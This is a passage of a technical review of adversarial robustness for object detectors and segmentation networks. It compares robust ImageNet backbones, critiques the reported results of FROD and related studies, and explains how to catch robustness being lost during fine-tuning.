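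- **A black-box attack.** AutoAttack includes one for classifiers, precisely to catch gradient masking, but SEA has none. Croce and colleagues left this to future work and warn that SEA can overestimate the robustness of defenses that mask gradients, though adversarially trained networks seldom do. As a partial check, they made perturbations on two less robust networks and applied them to a robust one. At 12/255 it kept at least 57.4% pixel accuracy, against 8.9% under SEA. If the borrowed perturbations had done more damage than the white-box attack, that would have been a sign of masking.

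## Choosing the robust backbone

Li et al. and Croce et al. each adversarially fine-tuned networks from several robust backbones under largely the same training settings. Their results give some idea of how much the choice of backbone matters, but the backbones differ in architecture, size and how well their ImageNet training went, and most comparisons change more than one of these at once.

### The available checkpoints

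Both teams mostly downloaded their robust backbones. The ResNet-50 comes from Salman and colleagues. For segmentation, Croce and colleagues took two ConvNeXts and a ViT-S, a small vision transformer, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). For detection, Li and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-T from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). They compared it with another from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022).

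Much stronger checkpoints exist. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four larger robust classifiers with human judgments. The last four rows of the table give the classifiers' scores.

| Backbone | Trained by | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Use in the two studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Salman | 64.0% | 35.0% | detection, segmentation |
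| ViT-S | Singh | 69.2% | 44.4% | segmentation |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti | not given | 44.4% | detection |
| ConvNeXt-T | Liu | not given | 48.8% | detection |
| ConvNeXt-T, modified first block | Singh | 72.7% | 49.5% | segmentation |
| ConvNeXt-S, modified first block | Singh | 74.1% | 52.4% | segmentation |
| ResNet-101 | Liu | 71.0% | 42.2% | none |
| ViT-B/16 | Liu | 74.7% | 49.7% | none |
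| ConvNeXt-L | Liu | 78.8% | 60.1% | none |
| Swin-L | Liu | 79.7% | 62.3% | none |

Small differences in this table mean little. Li and colleagues report 36.4% under attack for the ResNet-50, while Croce and colleagues report 35.0%. The scores of the four larger models come from a sample of 1,000 images, so they have a margin of error of about three points. Scores are also comparable only when they come from the same attack. The ResNet-101 scores 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a gap about as large as the one between the two ConvNeXt-T checkpoints that Li and colleagues compared.

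In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, none newer than 2024. The top entry is a Swin-L with the MeanSparse add-on, which has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy can't be compared with the plain Swin-L's 62.3% above because the two were measured on different sets of images.

There is also some reason to distrust MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained robust network. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the added operation. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain disappears. The ImageNet result might be more reliable, but a team that wants a large backbone loses little by starting with the plain Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L.

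Progress on the small models has been slower. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised the clean accuracy of a robust ResNet-50 from 64.02% to 65.48% and its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.92 points.

Robust checkpoints are not available for every detector. *PBCAT* (2025), a training method against physical attacks such as printed patches, still starts from the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues. It notes that the YOLO family of fast detectors uses custom backbones that have no robust checkpoints. A team committed to YOLO would have to do its own adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, which Li and colleagues estimate takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining.

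Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust models with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. In Croce and colleagues' list, the drop is 8.2 points for ConvNeXt-T and 12.0 for ViT-S.

### Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T

ConvNeXt-T has about as many weights as ResNet-50 and needs a similar amount of computation, so it is a natural replacement. Li and colleagues tried it in three detectors on COCO: Faster R-CNN; FCOS, which predicts a box directly from each position of the feature maps without anchors; and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to output a set of boxes. They trained and attacked all three at ε = 4/255.

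Each cell below gives AP50 on clean images, then AP50 under A_cls, the attack on the class loss. The percentages are ImageNet accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Robust backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (36.4%) | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, Debenedetti (44.4%) | 52.9 / 29.8 | 51.4 / 29.5 | 51.6 / 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, Liu (48.8%) | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

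With the better ConvNeXt-T, AP50 under one attack rose by 6.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 6.5 for FCOS and 4.3 for DN-DETR. Under the other two attacks, the gains were 3.5 to 6.6 points. These gains are large compared with the differences between the three detectors, which score within 2.5 points of one another on any given backbone.

Part of the gain comes from the ConvNeXt-T detectors' higher accuracy on clean images, not from robustness. The ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN keeps 52% of its clean AP50 under attack. If the ConvNeXt-T version kept the same share, it would score 28.7 under attack. It scores 32.4, so about 3.2 of the 6.9 points come from the higher clean score and the other 3.7 from keeping a larger share of it. By the same rough calculation, the higher clean score accounts for 3.9 of FCOS's 6.5 points and 1.6 of DN-DETR's 4.3.

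The total improvement matters most to someone deploying the detector. But to help explain robustness, the study lacks a useful control, an ordinary detector with a ConvNeXt-T backbone and no adversarial training at any stage. This would show how much of the improvement on clean images comes from ConvNeXt alone.

Detectors still perform poorly on small objects with the better backbone. Under A_cls, it raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-style AP from 22.2 to 28.7 on large objects, but only from 5.6 to 7.4 on small ones. FCOS scored highest on small objects, at 8.6.

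### Two pretraining recipes for one architecture

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T differ in both architecture and ImageNet robustness, so the two ConvNeXt-T rows in the table give a cleaner comparison. According to Li and colleagues, both rows use the same network and differ only in adversarial pretraining, with ImageNet scores under attack of 44.4% and 48.8%.

The more robust checkpoint gave better results for all three detectors, raising AP50 under A_cls by 2.6 points for Faster R-CNN, 2.2 for FCOS and 3.1 for DN-DETR. DN-DETR is the most informative case because its clean AP50 hardly changed, from 51.6 to 52.0, so almost all of its improvement under attack must come from better resistance to the perturbations. For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, the clean score rose about as much as the attacked score, so the better recipe may simply have produced better features overall.

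This is the best evidence that the quality of adversarial pretraining matters in its own right. Switching between two checkpoints of one architecture is also convenient, because it adds no computation when the detector runs. But the evidence comes from one pair of checkpoints, and Li and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs. A difference of two or three points in the same direction on three detectors is unlikely to be pure noise, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

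### Larger backbones

ConvNeXt-S is a deeper version of ConvNeXt-T. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet with each backbone on PASCAL VOC and attacked both models with SEA, their ensemble of three attacks. The table shows pixel accuracy followed by mIoU.

| ε | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 93.1 / 76.6 |
| 4/255 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 89.1 / 66.0 |
| 8/255 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 71.0 / 36.4 |
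| 12/255 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 27.6 / 6.2 |

The larger backbone adds between 0.7 and 1.8 points of mIoU but slightly lowers pixel accuracy at the two larger budgets. On these results alone, that is little improvement for the extra computation.

The comparison is unfair to ConvNeXt-S, however, because its ImageNet checkpoint for this experiment had 50 epochs of adversarial pretraining, while ConvNeXt-T's had 300. Croce and colleagues mention this as evidence that shorter pretraining works well enough. They list a single ImageNet score for ConvNeXt-S, 52.4%, but don't say whether it belongs to the 50-epoch checkpoint. The robustness gap between the two PASCAL VOC backbones may therefore have been smaller than the gap in the checkpoint table.

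Two other results suggest that size helps slightly more than this. When Croce and colleagues started from ordinary backbones, which avoids the unequal adversarial pretraining, ConvNeXt-S led by 2.6 points of mIoU at 4/255 instead of 1.1. On ADE20K, a harder dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, ConvNeXt-S initialized from a robust backbone led by 0.7 points of mIoU at 4/255 (17.9 against 17.2) and 2.3 points of pixel accuracy at 8/255.

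Neither study trained a detector or segmentation network on a backbone as large as ConvNeXt-L, which has 198 million weights. ConvNeXt-L is about ten points more robust on ImageNet than ConvNeXt-T, a far larger gain than the one from T to S. ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L would probably give a more robust detector, but adversarial fine-tuning would take more compute with a larger backbone.

### Moving computation from the head to the backbone

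If the backbone matters more than the head, a designer with a fixed time limit per image should spend more of that time on the backbone. Li and colleagues tested this by redesigning their three ConvNeXt-T detectors.

ConvNeXt-T has four stages with 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks. The redesign adds three blocks to the third stage, which produces the feature map C4. This increases the backbone from 27.6 to 31.2 million weights and from 91.0 to 105.4 billion operations per image. No robust checkpoint existed for this shape, so Li and colleagues pretrained it adversarially on ImageNet, using the settings of Liu, Dong and colleagues.

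They then shrank the heads. In Faster R-CNN and FCOS, they cut the number of channels from 256 to 192. A convolution's computation grows with the product of its input and output channels, so reducing both to three quarters leaves (3/4)² ≈ 56% of it. In FCOS, the measured computation outside the backbone fell to 57%, from 119.0 to 68.0 billion operations. In DN-DETR, they halved the transformer encoder from six layers to three.

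| Detector | Billion operations per image | Images per second | Clean AP50 | AP50 under A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 209.1 → 169.7 | 25.4 → 25.6 | 55.4 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 33.3 |
| FCOS | 210.0 → 173.4 | 24.5 → 25.3 | 53.8 → 55.0 | 31.7 → 33.3 |
| DN-DETR | 103.4 → 114.2 | 20.0 → 20.1 | 52.0 → 53.0 | 32.0 → 32.8 |

All three detectors improved under every attack without becoming slower. The speed gains are tiny, though. Faster R-CNN does a fifth less arithmetic but runs less than 1% faster. DN-DETR's total arithmetic went up because most of it was already in the backbone.

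The result gives fairly weak support to Li and colleagues' argument that the backbone plays the greater role in robustness. The clean scores rose by 1.0 to 1.2 points, about as much as the attacked scores, so the redesign may just be a slightly better detector. Li and colleagues also changed the backbone and the head together. Testing the deeper backbone with the original head, and the smaller head with the original backbone, would have separated the two effects. They also do not report the deeper backbone's ImageNet accuracy under attack, so the gain could come from more robust pretraining, more capacity or both.

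The redesign shows that these heads had unused capacity, but for most teams, one AP50 point is probably not worth an adversarial training run on ImageNet. Switching from ResNet-50 to an existing ConvNeXt-T checkpoint gains four to seven times as much and requires only a download.

### How far ImageNet robustness predicts the result

In detection, the ranking of the three backbones by ImageNet robustness matches their ranking by AP50 under A_cls for all three detectors. But with only three backbones, a random ordering would match one time in six, and the three detectors are not independent tests because they share backbones.

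For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, AP50 under attack also rises roughly linearly with the backbone's ImageNet robustness. Between the two ConvNeXt-T checkpoints, each extra point of ImageNet robustness came with 0.59 points of AP50 under attack for Faster R-CNN and 0.50 for FCOS. Extending those lines down to the ResNet-50's 36.4% robustness gives predicted scores of 25.1 for Faster R-CNN and 25.5 for FCOS, close to the actual 25.5 and 25.2. For these two detectors, the backbone's architecture seems to matter mainly through the ImageNet robustness it makes possible.

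DN-DETR does not fit the pattern. The same calculation predicts 23.3 for the ResNet-50, which scores 27.7. Going from the ResNet-50 to the weaker ConvNeXt-T added eight points of ImageNet robustness but only 1.2 points to DN-DETR's score, whereas going from the weaker to the better ConvNeXt-T added 4.4 and 3.1 points respectively. A line through two measurements gives only a crude prediction, and one unlucky training run could explain the anomaly.

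Segmentation results show more clearly that the backbone with higher ImageNet robustness does not always give the more robust model. On ADE20K, Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet on the robust ConvNeXt-T and a Segmenter on the robust ViT-S. The Segmenter uses transformers for both backbone and decoder and has 26 million weights in total, against the UPerNet's 60 million. The ConvNeXt-T is 5.1 points more robust on ImageNet than the ViT-S, and at 4/255 its UPerNet has the higher mIoU, 17.2 against 14.9. At 8/255, however, the Segmenter has higher pixel accuracy, 33.3% against 26.4%, and slightly higher mIoU, 5.3 against 4.9. At 12/255, its pixel accuracy is 8.9%, against 3.1% for the UPerNet.

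The decoders differ too, so the backbones may not have caused the reversal. But anyone choosing by the ImageNet column would have picked the network that does worse at 8/255. The ImageNet scores measure robustness only at 4/255, and the ranking of networks can change with the budget.

A ten-point gap on ImageNet is therefore a good reason to prefer one backbone over another, but a gap of one or two points is not. At the rates measured for Faster R-CNN and FCOS, the improvement in *Generalist++* would raise AP50 by about half a point, too little to detect without repeated runs. When two candidates are close, it makes more sense to fine-tune both briefly and attack the resulting networks at the intended ε.

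### Checks before training

The most useful check is to run the checkpoint as a classifier before removing its final layer. On a few thousand ImageNet validation images, its clean accuracy and its accuracy under a short PGD attack should be close to the published figures, with accuracy under PGD normally somewhat higher than under AutoAttack. This check finds most loading mistakes in minutes, whereas a mistake found only after adversarial fine-tuning wastes days.

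The model definition needs to match the architecture of the robust checkpoint. A standard ConvNeXt begins with a PatchStem, a single convolution that cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches. The robust ConvNeXts from Singh, Croce and Hein instead use a ConvStem, which reduces the resolution through several small overlapping convolutions. If the code builds a standard ConvNeXt and loads these weights with a setting that tolerates mismatches, the first block keeps its random values. Training will still run, but every later layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues' deeper ConvNeXt-T likewise needs a model definition with 12 blocks in the third stage.

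Normalisation is another common source of trouble. Reznik and colleagues' classifiers take images normalised by subtracting the ImageNet channel means and then dividing by the channel standard deviations. Some robust checkpoints include this step in the model, but detection toolkits usually do it when they load the data, so combining the two normalises the image twice.

Normalisation also changes the units of ε. The red channel has a standard deviation of 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 4/255 (0.0157) becomes 0.0157 / 0.229 = 0.0685 after normalisation. An attack that applies 0.0157 directly to the normalised image changes the red values by less than 1/255 instead of 4/255. A detector tested this way will look far more robust than it is, and adversarial fine-tuning with the same error will train against perturbations that are too small.

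The backbone's training resolution doesn't have to match the resolution used for detection or segmentation. The larger classifiers in the table trained on 224 × 224 images, whereas Li and colleagues' COCO detectors take images with a shorter side of 800 pixels and a longer side of up to 1,333. Convolutional backbones accept images of any size. A vision transformer stores a learned vector for each patch position, so the code has to interpolate these vectors when the image size changes. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image has 196 positions and a 512 × 512 image has 1,024. Segmenter normally starts from classifiers trained at 384 × 384, but Croce and colleagues used 224 × 224 because they found no robust classifiers at the higher resolution. Neither team measured how the mismatch affects performance.

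Finally, the checkpoint's budget and norm should suit the planned test. The ImageNet scores in the table are all for ℓ∞ perturbations at 4/255. Salman and colleagues' collection also contains ResNets trained at other budgets and under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each value. The file names are easy to confuse. Neither Li and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues compare backbones pretrained at different budgets, so it is unclear whether a detector meant to withstand 8/255 should start from a backbone trained at 8/255 or from a more accurate one trained at 4/255.

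## Training on clean images and what robustness survives

In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tested the approach that takes the least compute, which is to start from a robust backbone and then train on clean images. They used RetinaNet, which predicts all its boxes in one pass as SSD does, with a ResNet-50 backbone, and trained it on PASCAL VOC. They attacked the class loss with 10 steps of PGD and used a budget of ε = 8/255 throughout. They report AP50 as a fraction, so 0.648 means an AP50 of 64.8.

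| Backbone at the start | Clean AP50 | AP50 under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.648 | 0.0001 |
| Robust | 0.596 | 0.0039 |

The run with the robust backbone scored five points lower than the other run on clean images and less than half a point higher under attack. The two runs used the same settings apart from the checkpoint. Training updated three of the backbone's four blocks and left its batch-normalisation layers fixed.

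Awais and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. The clean detection loss depends only on the network's outputs for unperturbed images, so it doesn't penalise growing sensitivity to small changes. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ wᵢxᵢ, a perturbation of at most ε per pixel can change the score by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose the absolute values of the weights sum to 5, and clean training then gives 10,000 previously unused pixels a weight of 0.001 each because they help slightly. The clean loss falls, but the worst-case change triples from 5ε to 15ε.

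### Forgetting varies with the task

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that clean training does not always remove this much robustness. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) used two adversarially trained classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images, and the other on ImageNet. They adapted each to new datasets with clean images, either by training all the weights or by training only a new linear output layer on the frozen network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

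| Adversarial pretraining | New dataset | All weights trained | Only the output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 3.9% | 70.9% / 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenes) | 90.1% / 7.5% | 78.5% / 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.6% / 38.4% | 92.4% / 15.8% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image (scenes) | 93.9% / 85.8% | 91.2% / 85.3% |

The CIFAR-100 model behaves much like RetinaNet. Full training makes it more accurate but removes nearly all its robustness, while freezing keeps the robustness but leaves clean accuracy much lower. By contrast, the ImageNet model loses little robustness either way on scene photographs, and on CIFAR-10 full training leaves it more robust than freezing does. Nern and colleagues attribute the frozen model's poor robustness on CIFAR-10 to the difference between ImageNet photographs and enlarged 32-pixel images, since features that are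 stable on one kind of image can be unstable on another.

PASCAL VOC consists of ordinary photographs, so a change in image type is unlikely to explain why RetinaNet's robustness collapsed. The change of task is a more likely cause, because learning to place boxes probably changes the backbone's finer feature maps a great deal. The classification results don't settle this, but they are a reason not to assume that all robust backbones will lose their robustness as completely as RetinaNet's did.

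### FROD's repairs

FROD ("free robust object detection") is named for two changes that add no training compute. It retrains less of the backbone and updates the backbone's batch-normalisation statistics. FROD-DAT, a version that takes more compute, adds an imitation loss and a late phase of adversarial training.

Awais and colleagues trained detectors with zero to four of the ResNet-50's four blocks (outputs C2 to C5) unfrozen. Retraining more blocks raised AP50 on clean images but lowered it under attack. They recommend retraining at most one block, so that the rest of the backbone keeps its adversarially trained weights, although those frozen layers then can't adapt to detection.

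With the recommended setting and batch normalisation still fixed, the detector scored 0.641 on clean images and 0.102 under attack, compared with 0.596 and 0.0039 for the naive swap. Freezing should improve the score under attack, but the gain on clean images is unexpected because clean AP50 rose with more retraining in the block experiment. The two runs probably differed in some other way, so the number of blocks may not fully explain the increase to 0.102.

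**Updated batch-normalisation statistics.** A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel of a feature map. For an incoming value a, it outputs

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. During classifier training the layer computes μ and σ² from each batch and keeps a running average for later use. Detection toolkits usually freeze the ImageNet averages, because so few large images fit in a batch that fresh estimates would be noisy. Awais and colleagues let the averages update on the detection images.

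This doubled AP50 under attack, from 0.102 to 0.203, and raised clean AP50 from 0.641 to 0.671. The detector kept 30% of its clean AP50 under attack, up from 16%. This is the best-controlled comparison in *FROD*, since the two runs differ only in this setting.

Awais and colleagues attribute this to the statistics' dependence on the data. To see how a mismatch could do damage, suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on ImageNet, but a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the detection images. With the stored ImageNet values, the normalised channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, whereas later layers were trained on a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perturbation that moves the raw value by 1 then moves the normalised value by 1, but would move it by only 0.5 with updated statistics. If the detection images had the smaller spread,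 updating would amplify perturbations instead, so the direction of the effect is not guaranteed.

Salman and colleagues took the same precaution in their classification experiments. When they trained only a new output layer on a robust network, they froze the network's weights but let its batch statistics change. The precaution doesn't apply to ConvNeXt backbones, because they use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for each image and stores none.

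**The imitation loss.** Freezing preserves robustness by preventing adaptation. The imitation loss is meant to allow some adaptation while keeping the backbone's features close to the originals. Training keeps a fixed copy of the robust backbone, with weights θ′, and adds a penalty for the distance between its features and those of the backbone in training, with weights θ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imi}} = \sum_{l \in L} \big\| f^{\,l}_{\theta}(x) - f^{\,l}_{\theta'}(x) \big\|_p$$

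Here l indexes the backbone's blocks, f^l is the output of block l, and p specifies the norm. The factor λ weights the penalty relative to the detection loss.

On clean images alone, this did not work well. For λ between 0.1 and 1, the detectors scored 0.652 to 0.656 on clean images and 0.093 to 0.099 under attack, about half of what FROD reaches without the penalty. This is probably because the penalty compares the two backbones only at the clean image x. Two networks can output the same features for every training image and still respond very differently to slightly perturbed versions of those images. The runs may also have retrained more of the backbone than FROD does, since the penalty is meant to make that possible.

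**Delayed adversarial training.** FROD-DAT trains on clean images for the first 30 of its 50 epochs, then on perturbed images. It computes the perturbation δ with a single gradient step and uses x + δ in both the detection loss and the imitation loss. The imitation loss therefore compares the two backbones on perturbed images, where their features are most likely to diverge.

Awais and colleagues found that robustness improved as they moved the start of the adversarial phase from epoch 2 to epoch 35, with little gain after epoch 30, and declined with later starts. They also varied which loss the single-step attack targeted. Training with perturbations against the class loss produced a detector with an AP50 of 0.252 under attack, compared with 0.216 for the box loss and 0.212 for both together. They suggest that class-loss perturbations suit the backbone because its ImageNet training used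 only that kind.

It is unclear how much the imitation loss contributes to FROD-DAT. The runs that vary λ with adversarial training score 0.224 to 0.235 under attack and about 0.615 on clean images. None matches the main FROD-DAT result of 0.252 under attack and 0.648 on clean images, and there is no run with λ = 0 for comparison.

### FROD against CWAT

Awais and colleagues compare their detectors with CWAT, the class-weighted adversarial training method that starts from an ordinary backbone. These scores are for RetinaNet on PASCAL VOC. FGSM is a one-step attack that changes every colour value by the full ε. Both attacks target the class loss.

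| Detector | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.162 | 0.012 | 1× |
| CWAT | 0.513 | 0.325 | 0.224 | 13.47× |
| FROD | 0.671 | 0.498 | 0.202 | 1× |
| FROD-DAT | 0.648 | 0.534 | 0.252 | 1.91× |

CWAT is slow to train because every step needs seven extra forward and backward passes to build the perturbation. FROD-DAT needs one, and only in the last 20 epochs. By these figures, FROD comes within about two points of CWAT under PGD in less than a tenth of the training time, and it scores 16 points higher on clean images. FROD-DAT beats CWAT on both scores in a seventh of the time.

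The savings in computation are credible, since they follow from the number of passes. The robustness scores are harder to accept, mainly because they differ so much between the two attacks. Going from FGSM to PGD-10 cuts FROD's score by 59%, from 0.498 to 0.202, but CWAT's by only 31%. If extra steps strengthen the attack this much, ten steps are probably too few to find the worst perturbation. With 20 or 100 steps, FROD could easily lose more than CWAT, and FROD-DAT's 2.8-point lead could disappear. Awais and colleagues give no scores for longer attacks and don't state the PGD step size, even though step size alone was enough to overturn AARD's result.

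Li and colleagues re-evaluated CWAT in a harder test, where it kept an AP50 of 19.1 on Faster R-CNN, not far below the 22.4 that Awais and colleagues report for RetinaNet. Li and colleagues did not re-evaluate FROD.

The ordinary detector's scores are also inconsistent. Its AP50 is 0.752 on clean images and 0.012 under PGD-10 in this comparison, but was 0.648 and 0.0001 in the naive-swap experiment. Both detectors are supposed to be RetinaNets trained normally on PASCAL VOC. FROD's clean AP50 is eight points below the ordinary detector's if 0.752 is the right baseline, but two points above it if 0.648 is. The rows for the ordinary detector and CWAT may also come from a different set-up than the FROD rows, in which case the methods' scores are not directly comparable.

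#### The COCO scores

The COCO results mix AP50 with COCO-style AP. Awais and colleagues report both scores for their own detectors but only one per test for the others.

| Detector | Clean, COCO-style AP | Clean, AP50 | PGD-10, COCO-style AP | PGD-10, AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | – | – | 0.030 |
| CWAT | 0.237 | – | – | 0.142 |
| FROD | 0.249 | 0.415 | 0.068 | 0.121 |
| FROD-DAT | 0.216 | 0.356 | 0.088 | 0.153 |

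The ordinary detector's 0.451 looks too high for a COCO-style AP. Li and colleagues trained three ordinary ResNet-50 detectors, two of them with newer designs than RetinaNet, and these score between 0.405 and 0.419. The 0.451 may be an AP50 in the wrong column, and so may CWAT's clean score of 0.237. If CWAT's score is an AP50, it should be compared with FROD's AP50 of 0.415, and FROD's advantage on clean images is far larger than the one point in the table. But if both of CWAT's scores are COCO-style AP, its 0.142 under attack compares with 0.088 for FROD-DAT, and CWAT is clearly the more robust detector. The table doesn't support a ranking until someone establishes which metric the CWAT row uses.

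The text also claims that FROD is more robust than CWAT on both datasets, but FROD's PGD score is lower on both.

#### What holds up

Some of the evidence supports FROD. The method also worked on Faster R-CNN, where FROD scored 0.696 on clean images and 0.169 under PGD-10, and FROD-DAT scored 0.669 and 0.250. The FROD-DAT RetinaNet scored 0.576 under perturbations made for Faster R-CNN, much higher than the 0.252 it scored under perturbations made for RetinaNet itself, so this black-box check shows no sign of gradient masking.

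Freezing and updated statistics therefore seem to preserve some robustness. The increase from 0.004 to 0.2 under the same kind of attack is too large to dismiss, even if a stronger attack would lower the second number. The claim that FROD matches adversarial training is unproven. Even by its own reported figures, FROD loses 70% of its clean AP50 under attack with most of its robust backbone intact, which suggests a limit on what clean training can achieve.

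### Better clean detection from robust backbones

The robust backbone lowered the clean score in the naive swap, but the robust backbones of Salman and colleagues raised it. They trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and COCO. On COCO they also trained Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object (instance segmentation). They changed only the starting weights of the ResNet-50 and kept the default settings of Detectron2, a widely used detection toolkit. Their descriptions of the VOC detector are inconsistent about whether it had a feature pyramid.

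The robust backbones were adversarially trained under the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) at nine budgets: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. For COCO, Salman and colleagues first ran a short training schedule with the backbone from each budget. They then ran the full schedule with the three that had the highest AP and with the ordinary backbone, averaging over four runs. In all three tasks, the best robust backbone gave a higher AP than the ordinary one.

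Salman and colleagues plot the AP values without tabulating them, but in the text they compare their best robust backbones with Detectron2's published baselines. Those baselines start from a slightly different ordinary ResNet-50 that is known to work better with the toolkit. The robust backbones beat them on VOC detection and COCO instance segmentation but scored 0.07 AP lower on COCO detection, so a team already using the better ordinary checkpoint would gain nothing on that task.

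The apparent conflict with FROD most likely arises because the backbones differ in how robust they are. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 spread evenly would change each value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale, while a budget of 3 would change each by about two steps. Mild adversarial training lowers the classifier's accuracy only a little. The ResNet-50's clean ImageNet accuracy is 75.8% with ordinary training, 74.8% at a budget of 0.1 and 70.4% at 1, but it falls to 62.8% at 3 and 56.1% at 5. The ℓ∞ version at 4/255 gets 63.9%, so it loses about as much accuracy as the ℓ2 version at 3.

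Salman and colleagues could pick the best of these budgets for each task, and the choice affected their classification results. On Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 93.4% accuracy with full training. The robust one reached 94.5% at a budget of 0.03 and 90.0% at a budget of 5. The best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around a tenth of those values for most of the 12 classification datasets. Awais and colleagues do not name their checkpoint, but a backbone meant for attacks at 8/255 is probably at the strong end of the range, where clean accuracy suffers.

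Differences in what was frozen are a less likely explanation, because Detectron2's defaults also fix the batch-normalisation statistics and the earliest layers, much as the naive swap did. The selection procedure may account for a little of the gain, because it compares the best of several robust backbones with a single ordinary one.

Another experiment on COCO supports the explanation based on budgets. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained Mask R-CNN on COCO and UPerNet on ADE20K using four of the same ℓ2 ResNet-50s, with budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and updated all the weights. In both tasks, the clean score fell as the backbone's robustness increased. If the same holds in Detectron2, the backbones that help clean detection are the ones with little robustness to lose. Someone who chooses a robust backbone for its clean AP may therefore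 get a detector with no useful resistance to attacks at 4/255.

#### Corruptions are not attacks

Yamada and Otani tested detectors and segmentation networks on 15 synthetic corruptions, including noise, blur and simulated weather, which do not depend on the network. They never attacked the networks, so they did not measure how much AP50 or mIoU remains under PGD. One of their section headings states that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness to downstream tasks, but this refers to robustness to corruptions and is not direct evidence on forgetting.

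Even for corruptions, the data do not fully support the heading. Yamada and Otani measured the share of the clean score that each network lost on corrupted images. On ImageNet, the backbone with a budget of 0.1 was the most robust of the four by this measure. This ranking did not carry over to networks trained on COCO or ADE20K, where that backbone was the least robust, but stronger adversarial pretraining did go with smaller relative losses. A network with a smaller relative loss can still be worse on both clean and corrupted images. For example, a detector that falls from 40 AP to 24 loses 40%, while one that falls from 35 to 22 loses 37% but scores lower on both.

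In one of their side experiments, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained to resist corruptions and varied the learning rate while keeping the amount of training fixed. Smaller learning rates gave lower clean scores and smaller relative losses. Retraining fewer blocks had the same effect on adversarial robustness in RetinaNet. In both cases, keeping the weights closer to their robust starting point preserved more robustness but made the network worse at its new task.

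### How to catch forgetting

An ordinary training log doesn't show that a model is losing robustness, because the loss still falls and the clean score still rises. Someone watching only clean accuracy would have chosen the fully trained version of Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model over the frozen one. Testing with a weak attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. The ordinary RetinaNet in the CWAT comparison has no defense but still scores 0.162 under FGSM.

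An end-to-end attack, repeated during training, detects forgetting. Every few epochs, the test runs at least 20 steps of PGD against the whole detector's class loss on the same few hundred validation images, with a step size of about ε/4. A detector that starts from an ordinary backbone and trains with identical settings is tested the same way for comparison. Both will score low early on because their heads have learned little, so the share of clean AP50 that survives the attack is more informative than the attacked AP50 alone. If the robust-start detector's share drops towards the ordinary detector's, the backbone's advantage is gone. In the naive swap, the share at the end of training was 0.7%.

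A second measurement helps to find where the robustness was lost. Nern and colleagues define the adversarial sensitivity score of a network g on n images as

$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon}\ \big\| g(x_i + \delta) - g(x_i) \big\|_2$$

This is the average distance by which the worst perturbation can move the features. It needs no labels, and PGD can estimate it by maximizing the distance instead of a loss. For a classifier with a linear output layer W trained with cross-entropy, they prove that

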